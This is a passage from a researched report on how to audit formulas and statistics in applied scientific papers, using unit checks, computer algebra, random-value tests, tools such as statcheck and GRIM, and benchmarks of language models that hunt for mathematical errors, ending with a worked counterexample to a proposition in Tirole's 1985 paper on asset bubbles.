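Economics and policy papers need more preparation because standard unit libraries don't distinguish 2015 dollars from 2025 dollars, or tonnes of carbon from tonnes of carbon dioxide. The auditor has to define these as separate units. Strict rules can also produce false positives. For example, the argument of a logarithm should be a pure number, but economists routinely take the logarithm of an income in dollars, which is harmless when only differences between logarithms matter, because switching to cents adds the same constant to each one.

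### Equality by computer algebra

To check the predator formula, the auditor substitutes *N*\* into the growth rate and asks the computer algebra system to simplify the result, which should be zero. It is zero for the correct formula. The flipped sign leaves −2*m*²*h*/(*e* + 2*mh*), and the dropped *a* leaves

*m*(*a* − 1)(*e* − *mh*)/(*e* − *mh* + *amh*).

Neither is zero in general, so this step catches both errors. It can't catch the omitted condition, because the algebra is correct even where the result is biologically impossible. At *m* = 1, for example, a prey density of −100 makes the growth rate exactly zero.

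A remainder in this example proves that the formula is wrong, because the expressions contain only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A system can always put such expressions over a common denominator and multiply everything out. But Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that once sines, exponentials and absolute values are allowed, no procedure can decide for every expression whether it equals zero. When a system fails to reduce one of these more general expressions to zero, it may not have found the right steps.

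Computer algebra systems often fail to confirm difficult formulas that are correct. In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) translated formulas from a standard reference work into the language of Mathematica. Specialists have edited and proofread that work for years, so nearly all of its formulas are presumably correct. Mathematica reduced the difference between the two sides to zero for only 1,235 of 4,713 formulas, or 26%, and Maple, a competing system, did about as well. The reference work covers advanced functions that few applied papers use, so the failure rate for routine derivations should be much lower. Even in a routine derivation, a failed simplification doesn't show that a formula is wrong, so the auditor should record it as unresolved and test the formula with random values.

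A result of zero isn't always trustworthy either. *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions* (2019) reports that Maple's simplification command wrongly returned zero for one expression. Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that their translator had read a function *f* as an ordinary variable, and the mistranslated formula passed both the algebraic and the numerical test. They also found that Mathematica, with one setting changed, added a stray ln *z* to the integral of e⁻ᵗ/*t* from *z* to infinity. At *z* = 2 that turns 0.05 into 0.74, so evaluating the integral numerically exposes the mistake.

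Many wrong or missing simplifications come from assumptions about signs. The square root of *x*² is *x* only if *x* is not negative, and SymPy does not simplify the root unless the user declares *x* positive. The expressions (1/*z*)^½ and 1/*z*^½ are equal for positive *z*, but at *z* = −1 a computer gives *i* for the first and −*i* for the second. If an auditor declares too few assumptions, correct steps will fail the check.

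Declaring too much is worse, because it can hide an error. Declaring *N*\* positive because it is a density implies *e* > *mh*, the condition the paper left out, and the system may then use that condition without printing it. It is safer to declare only what the paper states and see what further conditions the system reports. In the tests by Greiner-Petter and colleagues, Mathematica sometimes returned zero only under a condition. In 15 of 65 such cases, the reference work gave the condition in its prose but not in the data attached to the formula.

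### Random values

The next step is to choose random numbers for the parameters and calculate both sides. With *a* = 0.3, *h* = 0.2, *e* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.4, the correct formula gives a prey density of 3.17, at which births and deaths are both 0.4 per day. The formula with the flipped sign gives 2.30, at which births are only 0.303 per day while deaths are still 0.4.

Convenient values are a bad choice because they can hide errors. The remainder for the dropped *a* contains the factor *a* − 1, so testing the formula at *a* = 1 misses the error. Testing at *h* = 0 also misses the flipped sign, because its remainder vanishes there.

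Random values seldom have this problem. A polynomial of degree *d* in one variable has at most *d* roots, so if the auditor picks the variable at random from a set of *S* numbers, the chance of hitting a root is at most *d*/*S*. The Schwartz–Zippel bound extends this to any number of variables. If a polynomial of total degree *d* is not identically zero, and the auditor picks each variable independently from the same *S* numbers, all equally likely, then

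probability that the polynomial comes out as zero ≤ *d*/*S*.

To apply the bound to a claimed equality between fractions, the auditor first multiplies out the denominators. The flipped sign then leaves a remainder of −2*am*²*h*, which has degree 4. If each parameter is drawn from a set of 1,000 numbers, the probability of missing the error is at most 0.4% in a single trial and at most about 10⁻²⁴ in ten independent trials. The auditor doesn't need to know the remainder, only an upper limit on its degree. The bound on the probability of a miss rises if the auditor discards values that break a condition such as *e* > *mh*, and it doubles if half the draws remain.

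The bound assumes exact arithmetic, which a computer algebra system can do with fractions. With ordinary decimals, the auditor has to decide how small a difference counts as zero. Greiner-Petter and colleagues accepted anything below 0.001. At the original values, the flipped sign leaves a growth rate of −0.067 per day, which fails that test. If the paper gave its rates per minute, the same error would leave −0.00005 and pass. Comparing the difference with the size of the two sides, here 0.133 and 0.2, is safer because the ratio of the difference to either side doesn't depend on the unit of time.

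The bound also doesn't cover logarithms, exponentials or formulas with thresholds. Random values usually expose errors in logarithms and exponentials anyway, but they can easily miss errors in formulas with thresholds. If a tax formula is wrong only for incomes between $50,000 and $51,000, random incomes up to $200,000 will land in that band once in 200 tries on average. The auditor should therefore test each side of every threshold separately.

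A failed numerical test proves an error only if the formula is supposed to hold at the values tested. To check their method, Greiner-Petter and colleagues ran numerical tests on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed, and 94 failed. Most failed because the formula is undefined at the values tested, and 12 failed because the values broke a condition stated only in the surrounding text.

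Admissible values can also reveal an omitted condition, but only if the auditor checks that the answer makes sense. If the paper allows any positive death rate, some random draws will have *m* > *e*/*h* and give a negative prey density. An auditor who checks only that both sides are equal will see no problem. (A proof assistant would likewise accept a proof that the growth rate is zero, but not a proof that *N*\* is positive, until somebody added the condition.)

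### Special cases and approximations

An auditor can check a formula by using input values for which the answer is already known. *Sensemaking of physics equations* gives the example of an object sliding down a slope. At 90 degrees the object is in free fall, so the formula for its acceleration must give the acceleration of gravity. An angle such as 27 degrees is less useful because nobody knows the right answer without measuring it.

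In the predator example, setting *h* = 0 gives *N*\* = *m*/(*ae*) = 5, the prey density that predators need if eating takes no time. The correct formula and the one with the flipped sign both pass this test. But predators that spend time on each catch must need more prey, so *N*\* must be above 5 when *h* = 0.5. The correct formula gives 6.67, and the one with the flipped sign gives 4. A reader can check which way a result should move in seconds, without software.

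Approximations need a different test, because their two sides aren't supposed to be equal. Suppose the paper says that for short handling times

*N*\* ≈ (*m*/(*ae*))(1 + *mh*/*e*).

At *h* = 0.5 this gives 6.25 instead of 6.67, an error of 0.42. The error is 0.089 at *h* = 0.25 and 0.021 at *h* = 0.125. Each time *h* halves, the error falls to roughly a quarter, as it should for an approximation that omits only terms in *h*² and higher. If the paper had a minus sign in front of *mh*/*e*, the error would only halve. This test shows whether the approximation has the right form, but the auditor still must check that it is accurate enough at the values the paper uses.

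### Recomputing printed numbers

The last step is to put the paper's parameter values into its formulas and compare the results with the printed numbers. This catches arithmetic slips and many misprints, but not a wrong formula that the author used consistently. With the flipped sign, the printed result will be 4, and an auditor who uses the printed formula will also get 4. The auditor should therefore recompute from the earliest equation available, here the growth rate.

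| Check | Flipped sign | Dropped *a* | Omitted condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Substitution by computer algebra | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Random values, both sides compared | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Random values, *N*\* must be positive | Passes | Passes | Fails if *m* can exceed *e*/*h* |
| Printed number against printed formula | Passes | Passes | Passes |

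Rounded inputs can make a numerical check inconclusive. If the four parameters are measurements rounded to one digit, *a* could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, and *N*\* anything from 2.6 to 23.5. A printed value of 4 would then be no evidence of an error, although the algebra still shows that the formula is wrong. If the parameters are instead values chosen for a simulation, they are exact and the answer must be 6.67.

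Statcheck, the program behind many of the error counts in psychology, applies this reasoning to p-values. Nuijten and colleagues explain that it converts the article to plain text and searches for test results in American Psychological Association format, which give a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on the sample size) and a p-value. It then recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom and compares the result with the printed value, allowing for rounding.

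For example, an article might report *t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05. Statcheck accepts this result because the printed 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05. A *t* of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, but a *t* of 2.05 gives 0.0498. Rounding can't explain the *p* < .03 that Veldkamp and colleagues quote, because the recalculated value stays close to 0.47 across the range of values that could round to the printed statistic.

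Statcheck assumes that tests are two-sided. If a p-value is wrong for a two-sided test but right for a one-sided test, the program searches the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and accepts the result if it finds any of them. This avoids many false positives, but a single such term anywhere in the article makes the program accept every p-value that is half the correct two-sided value.

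Statcheck also misses results in tables and results with an effect size printed between the test statistic and the p-value. In one comparison by Nuijten and colleagues, it read 775 of the 1,148 results collected by hand. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* summarises another comparison, in which it read 648 of 1,120. A statcheck report with no errors therefore covers only about 60% of the test results in a typical psychology article, and none of the mathematics that produced the tests. Version 1.6.1, from October 2026, may do better on PDF files, since statcheck's *NEWS* (2026) lists improved reading of minus signs, "<", "=" and two-column pages.

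The statcheck website reports an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9% for the results the program reads. Accuracy is a poor guide here too, since a program that accepted all 1,148 results in the comparison would have been 95.7% accurate. Statcheck raised 56 flags there, and 11 were false positives because the program ignores the adjustments authors make to p-values when they run many tests. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* lists another cause of false positives, the use of a decimal comma instead of a point. A person should check each flag against the article.

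GRIM, the test for impossible averages, needs only an average and the number of people. Suppose an article reports an average of 5.19 from 28 people who each gave a whole-number score. The scores must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average that rounds to 5.18, and 146 gives one that rounds to 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible.

With 28 people, an average can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so GRIM would catch about 72% of averages whose decimals are wrong at random. It would catch 10% with 90 people and none with 100 or more.

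*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) sets out when a failure is meaningful. The scores must be whole numbers, so ages recorded in fractions of a year don't qualify. The auditor must also know how each score was calculated. If each of the 28 scores were the average of three whole-number ratings, there would be 84 ratings, and a total of 436 would give the 5.19 that seemed impossible. A critic reported impossible averages in a set of experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, and the researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible.

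GRIM also depends on the number of decimals reported. With 16 people, an average of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not, so a program that drops the final zero during extraction can hide an error. For averages at the edge of a rounding interval, the result can also depend on the rounding rule. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients reported an average of 5.67 for 40 people on a whole-number scale. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which normally rounds up to 5.68, so the reported average fails the test but would pass if the software rounded halves down. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values, but the borderline failure would have been weak evidence by itself.

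### Models in standard formats

Authors can save the auditor most of the work of extracting a model from a paper by publishing it in a machine-readable format. For biological models the usual choice is the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), which about 280 programs support. Validation software checks that an SBML file follows the rules of the format, for example that it declares every symbol its equations use. It can also compare units if the author has declared them. Tiwari and colleagues recommend a checklist for authors and journals that includes using a standard format and checking the syntax.

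A valid file can still contain the wrong model. The predator model with a flipped sign would pass validation, because its syntax is correct with either sign. This is a practical problem, since nearly half of the models that authors had submitted to BioModels in SBML did not directly reproduce their published graphs.

The file also has to match the article. Tiwari and colleagues found that a name such as "alpha" could mean one thing in an article's equations and something else in its code. The BioModels curators therefore compared the equations and values in each submitted file with the article before running it. They also used different software from the article's, so a fault in the original software was less likely to produce the same wrong graph twice.

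## Checking with a language model, and how many errors it finds

Recomputation tests the formulas an auditor extracts from a paper. It works poorly when the paper leaves out a condition or draws a conclusion that goes beyond the derivation. A language model reads the prose together with the formulas, so it can look for these errors as well as wrong algebra. In tests from 2026, the best models found between two thirds and nine tenths of the mathematical errors the testers knew about. However, the tested papers came mostly from mathematics, physics and machine learning, and many of the mathematical errors the models reported were not errors.

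### From volunteers to conference tools

The volunteers of the Black Spatula Project started work in December 2024. YesNoError, a company financed through a cryptocurrency, began checking papers at about the same time. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, name the Black Spatula Project as their inspiration. They propose that models should only look for errors, which would leave human referees more time to judge whether a paper is new and important.

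Conferences and laboratories soon built their own checkers. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, gave every main-track submission for its 2026 meeting a review labelled as AI-generated. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that Google offered to authors shortly before the deadlines for STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, and ICML, a conference on machine learning. It reviewed more than 4,700 manuscripts across the two. Authors can also pay for a service such as Refine or use a free one, such as Skepthical or Stanford University's Agentic Reviewer.

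### Running a model audit

The simplest audit is to upload a PDF and ask for a list of errors. Zhang and Abernethy compared this with supplying the paper's LaTeX source. They used 245 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, whose authors had withdrawn them from the preprint server arXiv and explained what was wrong. Each model could report up to five problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when given PDFs, reported no problem in 65% of the papers and found the authors' error in only 11%. When given the source, it found the error in 24%. OpenAI's o3 did about equally well with either format (48% and 51%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the source, possibly because the source version lacked images and page numbers.

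Poor text conversion causes false flags from language models too. In pilot runs for *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), models flagged garbled formulas as errors in the original papers. The LaTeX source is therefore probably the better input here as well, with the PDF kept for checking the flagged errors.

The prompt should ask for errors explicitly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two older open-weight models review them. With a prompt for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to check the paper's numbers and claims against its tables and figures raised that to 22.2%. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

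Checking a long paper can take more reasoning than a model can do in one run, so Google's tool first divides the paper into overlapping segments and gives the harder ones more computing time. Separate runs then check each segment with access to the whole paper. A final run merges their reports and searches the web to check any theorem or reference that might not exist.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as a series of blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The language model then checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results it relies on are correct. For the predator model, one block might have the premises that *a*, *h*, *e* and *m* are positive and the conclusion that *m*/(*a*(*e* − *mh*)) is a positive density. Listing the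 premises beside the conclusion makes it hard to overlook that the condition *e* > *mh* is missing. Because the rewriting can change the argument, the language model also compares the blocks with the original and corrects any differences.

Models give different answers each time, so an auditor can run the same check repeatedly and combine the flags. This raises recall but usually lowers precision. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, in each run, lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. Ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of finding it, but somebody would have to check about 100 flags.

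Repeating the check also helps less than this calculation suggests. In the tests by Son and colleagues, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in four runs. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found 56%. Some errors must therefore be much harder to find than others, and further runs of the same model will keep missing them.

Different checkers are more likely to catch errors that the others miss. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Skepthical and a version of Claude with programming tools each caught at least 80% of the numerical errors in a set of astrophysics papers, but the errors they caught overlapped no more than expected by chance.

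A model can use tools to check suspected errors by calculation. Skepthical has a separate mathematics module, which runs the unit, algebra and random-value checks on a paper's central formulas. If the paper quotes a formula without deriving it, a model also compares it with the standard form. This can catch a wrong starting equation, which algebra checks alone would miss. Finally, a model uses these results to classify each formula as passing, failing or uncertain.

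Skepthical's reviews identified 31 of the planted mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, but the mathematics module, despite its careful procedure, identified only 7 of them. The models that read the whole paper found most of the rest. The module for numerical statements did better, with 27 of 36.

The audit should end in a structured list of flags, each with a location, the quoted passage, an explanation and a severity. Skepthical automatically discards some numerical flags if the quoted passage does not appear in the paper. A prose summary of the flags needs its own check. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs in statistics papers and has one model write up the findings of several others. The draft reports contained errors in every run, such as a suggested correction that none of the checkers had proposed. A separate fact check caught these errors before delivery.

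These reviews are inexpensive. Zubeldia and colleagues paid about 50 cents for a single-model review of one of the astrophysics papers, and it took a minute or two. A Skepthical review cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes.

### The first benchmarks

In 2025, models did badly on SPOT, a test that Son and colleagues built from 83 papers in ten scientific fields. The papers contained 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. The best model, o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Only 37 of the errors were in equations or proofs, and 27 were duplicated images. The precision figure is also very pessimistic, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that was not on their list as false, although they judged from case studies that the models had rarely found real errors missing from the list. Zhang and Abernethy instead had two models judge each flag on its merits, and estimated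 o3's precision at about 30%.

The other test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used language models to plant 713 errors in ICML papers, each invalidating one of the paper's main claims. A checker could return ten passages, ranked from most to least suspicious. GPT-5 did best, including the planted error in its ten passages in 39.1% of cases and in its first three in 19.2%.

Jayaram and colleagues later tested Google's tool on SPOT, using only the 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%), and the full tool, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). This is good evidence that dividing a paper and using more computation helps, although 29 errors is a small sample. It is weaker evidence of progress since 2025, because the original 21.1% included duplicated images and came from a stricter grading method. On equations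 and proofs alone, o3 had found 62.6% in four attempts.

Jayaram and colleagues did not report precision on these papers. In a survey of authors who used the tool, 56% of respondents from STOC and 65% from ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Among the most common complaints was that the tool falsely claimed a proof was wrong.

### Errors that authors later corrected

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, introduced a larger and more recent test, MathErrataBench, in November. It contains 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate solutions. Most of its 717 known issues come from the authors' corrections in later versions. Each model tested received the LaTeX source of the uncorrected version and returned a list of issues, and another model checked which of them matched the known ones.

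GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 found about 54%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. GPT-6 Astra also found 45 of the 47 issues rated serious. An issue is rated serious if repairing it needs an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, or if no repair is known. The rating does not depend on whether the affected result is central to the paper, so a serious issue could leave the main conclusion intact.

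These scores measure only recall. GPT-6 Astra returned about 15 flags per paper, and the other models returned between 2 and 7. Over 200 papers, GPT-6 Astra produced about 3,000 flags, of which only about 555 matched the list of known issues. The rest could be genuine errors that the authors never corrected, or they could be false positives. The test did not penalise unmatched flags, so a model could improve its score by flagging more.

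The average scores of the 11 models show which errors are hardest to find.

| Kind of issue | Issues | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Text claims more than the mathematics supports | 131 | 35% |
| Other false statement | 35 | 32% |

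Some of these errors also occur in applied papers. According to one theorem, the error of an approximation shrinks with the fourth power of the step size *h*, but expanding the formula gives only the third power. The halving test would catch this, since halving *h* would cut the error to about an eighth instead of a sixteenth. The missing premises resemble the omitted condition *e* > *mh*, and the overclaims in the text resemble the conclusion that monopolists always pass on half of a tax. Models find many such errors that recomputation would not catch, but the average model overlooked more than half of the missing premises and about two thirds of the overclaims.

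GPT-6 Astra found every listed issue and classified each one correctly, including its severity, in only 12% of the papers. It found every listed issue in 46% of the papers, whether or not it classified them all correctly. The 46% figure is more useful to an auditor who will judge severity independently.

Barkallah and colleagues built a similar test, ArxivMathGradingBench, from 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors disclosed when they posted a new version. They used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs, both their block-by-block method and a direct request for errors missed roughly 40% of the errors, though the block method found more errors and raised fewer flags that matched no disclosed error. The scoring compared only locations, so a checker that named the right lemma but gave a wrong reason would still get credit.

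In their second test, a reported error counted only if the reason given was right. The test used 16 AI-written proofs for research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With one run of GPT-5.5 per proof, the block method had a recall of 66% and a precision of 77%, compared with 54% and 76% for the direct method. The difference in recall is about three errors, so it could easily be chance. An auditor of published papers should expect lower precision, because 13 of the 16 proofs were badly flawed, and a reported error is more likely to be real when most of the proofs contain one.

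### Planted errors and clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues measured recall and false positives on the same papers. They made four copies each of 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. One copy had no planted errors. Each of the other three had one error in its mathematics, one in its numbers, one in its citations and one of a general kind. Each paper received each type of error once in each of three grades (subtle, clear and blatant), except for one astrophysics paper that had too few equations for the mathematical errors. This gave 357 planted errors, 87 of them mathematical.

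A subtle mathematical error might be a coefficient of 4 where the paper had 2. A clear one might be a missing term, and a blatant one might be adding a mass to a number with no units. Panels of three models from different companies decided whether a review had identified each error.

The researchers gave three models a one-sentence request for a referee report, a short 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error, and a long 5,946-word prompt with Skepthical's instructions. They also gave these prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used the same Claude Opus 4.7 model but could run code. The table shows the share of mathematical errors that each checker found, and the share of its flags on the clean copies that were clearly false.

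| Checker | Prompt | Found, astrophysics | Found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 73.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 90.5% | 91.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 75.6% | 91.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 32.5% | 40.0% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 52.4% | 86.4% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
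| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 55.0% | 77.8% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 2.4% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 40.5% | 80.0% | 27.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 45.2% | 62.2% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 19.0% | 24.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code | Short | 71.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code | Long | 71.4% | 71.1% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
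| Skepthical | Its own | 73.8% | 77.8% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Each detection rate is based on at most 45 errors, so it could be off by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the largest differences are far too large to be due to chance. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 74% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2% (one of 42). Better instructions helped the weaker models most. A statement in an audit report that "an AI" checked the mathematics is therefore of little use unless the report names the model and gives the prompt.

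With the long prompt, being able to run code raised detection of mathematical errors in astrophysics from 55% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 71% for Claude Code. It made no clear difference in machine learning, where the papers contained fewer equations. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code did worse overall than the plain model. It read the PDF and replied without running any code, whereas with the long prompt it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the astrophysics papers. An auditor who wants Claude Code to do calculations has to ask for them and check that it did them.

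More obvious errors were only slightly easier to find. On average, the main systems found 55% of subtle mathematical errors in machine learning papers and 64% of blatant ones. In astrophysics they found 47% of subtle errors, 40% of clear ones and 59% of blatant ones, which is too irregular to count as a trend. A checker that catches small slips may therefore still miss large ones.

The false-positive columns combine flags of every kind, which hides a higher error rate among mathematics flags. Pooled over the main systems, 30% of the mathematics flags on the clean astrophysics papers were false, and 67% on the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general flags. Mathematics flags produced half of all false positives in both fields. A checker can have a low overall false-positive rate because it rarely comments on the mathematics, as was the case for Claude Opus 4.7 with the one-sentence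 prompt. In astrophysics, the short prompt instead gave GPT-5.5 its best detection rate, but its share of false flags was five times as high as with the long prompt, and most of the extra false positives were mathematical.

The verdicts on false positives are less certain than those on detection. Skepthical's own mathematics module decided whether the mathematics flags were right, so a blind spot in the module could make Skepthical look better than it is. The researchers also kept ambiguous flags separate, and some of these were probably false too. For one paper, a human annotator checked the detection verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the annotator rejected.

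The citation errors resemble the misread formula in the black plastic study. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of these errors because it always downloads and reads the cited papers. No other system in the main comparison found more than 27%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did.

### Human referees

Human referees also miss many errors. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which experts overlooked major errors and still recommended the paper for publication. In one such experiment, published in 1998, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent its reviewers an invented drug trial with ten major errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of them on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Ten years later, researchers at the *BMJ* reported a similar experiment with 607 reviewers, who found an average of 2.58 of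 the nine major errors in the first test paper, or 29%. Training helped only slightly.

These experiments come from medicine, so in one respect they are closer to applied work than the model benchmarks are. However, the planted errors were mostly faults in the trial's design, analysis or reporting, and there were few derivations to check. The referees were also writing a general assessment and had not been asked to search for errors line by line, so the fairest comparison is with models given a one-sentence request for a referee report. Zubeldia and colleagues found that such models caught between 12% and 61% of all the planted errors in astrophysics, so some did worse than the medical referees and some did much better. This comparison is rough, because neither Zubeldia and colleagues nor the K2-Horizon team had referees search the same papers as the models.

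For mathematics, what authors report after using a checker may be better evidence. Jayaram and colleagues note that referees rarely check a STOC submission's proofs in full. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered their survey, 12% said that Google's tool had found an error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, as did 35% of 733 ICML authors. Authors whom the tool had helped may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the tool found errors that the authors had missed and that referees might well have missed too.

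### Why a benchmark score may not apply to an audit

A planted error is often easier to find than the same error made by an author. Suppose a tester flips the sign in the predator formula of a correct paper. The printed prey density is still 6.67, so a checker can notice that it doesn't match the formula. An author who flipped the sign while solving the equation would have printed 4 and built the discussion on it, and a checker could find the mistake only by redoing the algebra. One of the subtle errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted was of the easier kind, a wrong sign in a formula whose general version appeared correctly elsewhere in the paper.

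Testers also decide how difficult the errors are. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that models quickly reached the maximum score, so the new version needed subtler errors, some made by deleting key clauses. The same model could therefore score very differently on two sets of planted errors.

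Errors that authors corrected are more natural, but they include only those that somebody noticed. A model may have lower recall on errors that no reader has found in ten years. But authors missed the corrected errors when proofreading, so these may be harder to find than typical slips in a first draft. The list of errors for each paper is also incomplete, so a flag on a real but unlisted error counts as false, and measured precision is lower than true precision.

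Contamination usually raises a score. If a model's training data included the corrected version of a paper or its retraction notice, the model may recognise the error without reasoning about the mathematics. A checker that can search the web might find the notice during the test, so Zhang and Abernethy turned searching off. Zubeldia and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing papers posted after every model's training data ended. The risk is greater for MathErrataBench, which includes preprints from 2024 whose corrections have been public for some time, and for recent models tested on SPOT.

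A flag that contradicts an expert is not always a false positive, because the answer key may also be wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used AI to review FrontierMath, its collection of 350 difficult mathematics problems, and then revised 135 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The organisers of the Leipzig benchmark corrected four of their own answers during testing, and in three of those cases the new answer was the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

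None of these tests samples routine derivations from applied papers. The psychology benchmark comes from an applied field, but its errors concern statistics, measurement and causal claims, and it did not measure false positives. The others use proofs, numerical methods, astrophysics or machine learning. Language models may do better on an equilibrium condition or a sample-size formula, which needs only steps found in many textbooks. They may do worse on a cost estimate whose error lies in a cited source or a spreadsheet. MathErrataBench leaves out typos, so it gives little evidence of how well language models find the misprinted constants and decimal points that are common in biological models.

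An auditor can get a more relevant figure by planting errors in a few papers from the field in question and running the intended model and prompt on them. Generating the 177 planted errors in astrophysics cost Zubeldia and colleagues less than a dollar. Most of the effort would go into making the errors realistic by carrying each one through to the later formulas, numbers and conclusions, as an author who had made the mistake would have. The auditor should also run the checker on unaltered copies and have someone rework every step it flags.

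## Trials on published economic theory

The benchmarks in mathematics, physics and machine learning do not show how well a language model would check an economics paper that referees had already approved. In the spring of 2026, Toda, an economist at Emory University, tested this on four published papers whose errors he had helped to find or correct. He reports in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) that most models at first accepted the flawed proof and changed their answer once he pointed to the weak step. The best model did better on some of the papers. All four papers are theoretical, and their proofs are harder than most routine derivations.

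### Two errors about limits

The oldest of the four is Jean Tirole's "Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations" (1985), which has more than 2,000 citations. In its model, people work when young and live off their savings when old. The young divide their savings between capital, such as machines, and an asset that pays dividends, such as land. The asset has a bubble if its price is higher than the present value of its dividends, which is what all future dividends are worth today at the going interest rate.

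According to Proposition 1(c) of the paper, the asset must have a bubble if *R* < *G*ᵈ < *G*. Here *R* is the interest factor the economy would settle at without the asset (a loan of 1 pays back *R* a generation later), and *G*ᵈ and *G* are the factors by which dividends and the population grow per generation.

Tirole argues by contradiction, supposing that there is no bubble. The asset's value per head then shrinks to zero, and he infers that the economy comes to resemble one without the asset, so that the interest factor converges to *R*. Such convergence would be impossible, because at *R* the dividends grow faster than discounting reduces them, and their present value would be infinite.

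Pham and Toda (2025) show in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* that the inference about the interest factor is wrong. The interest factor rises without limit as capital per worker falls to zero. If capital shrinks together with the asset, the asset can become tiny and still absorb most of what the young save. Capital then keeps shrinking, and the interest factor never comes near *R*.

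Their counterexample assumes that a worker with capital *k* produces *Ak* log(1 + 1/*k*). Take *A* = 16, let the young save half their wage, let the population double every generation, and let the asset pay a total dividend of 1 each time. Without the asset, capital would settle at 3 per worker and *R* would be 0.60. Dividends do not grow, so the proposition's condition holds (0.60 < 1 < 2). This is what happens if the economy starts with one worker and very little capital:

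| Generation | Capital per worker | Asset value per worker | Interest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00139 | 0.00987 | 89 |
| 1 | 0.00062 | 0.00438 | 102 |
| 2 | 0.00028 | 0.00197 | 115 |
| 3 | 0.00013 | 0.00090 | 128 |
| 10 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000044 | 213 |

The asset's value per worker falls toward zero, as Tirole said it would, but the asset remains worth about seven times as much as the capital. Its price in generation 0 equals the present value of its dividends, 1/102 + 1/(102 × 115) + …, or 0.00987, so there is no bubble.

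Pham and Toda compare this economy to Spain in the 16th and 17th centuries, when silver from the colonies paid for imports and domestic manufacturing declined. They also show that the proposition holds if the economy starts with enough capital and the dividends are small enough. The original error is therefore a missing condition, like the omitted *e* > *mh* in the predator model. An auditor could have found it by calculating the economy's path from several starting points. The error is severe for the proposition but minor for the later literature, which mostly cites Tirole's results for assets that pay no dividends, and those results are valid.

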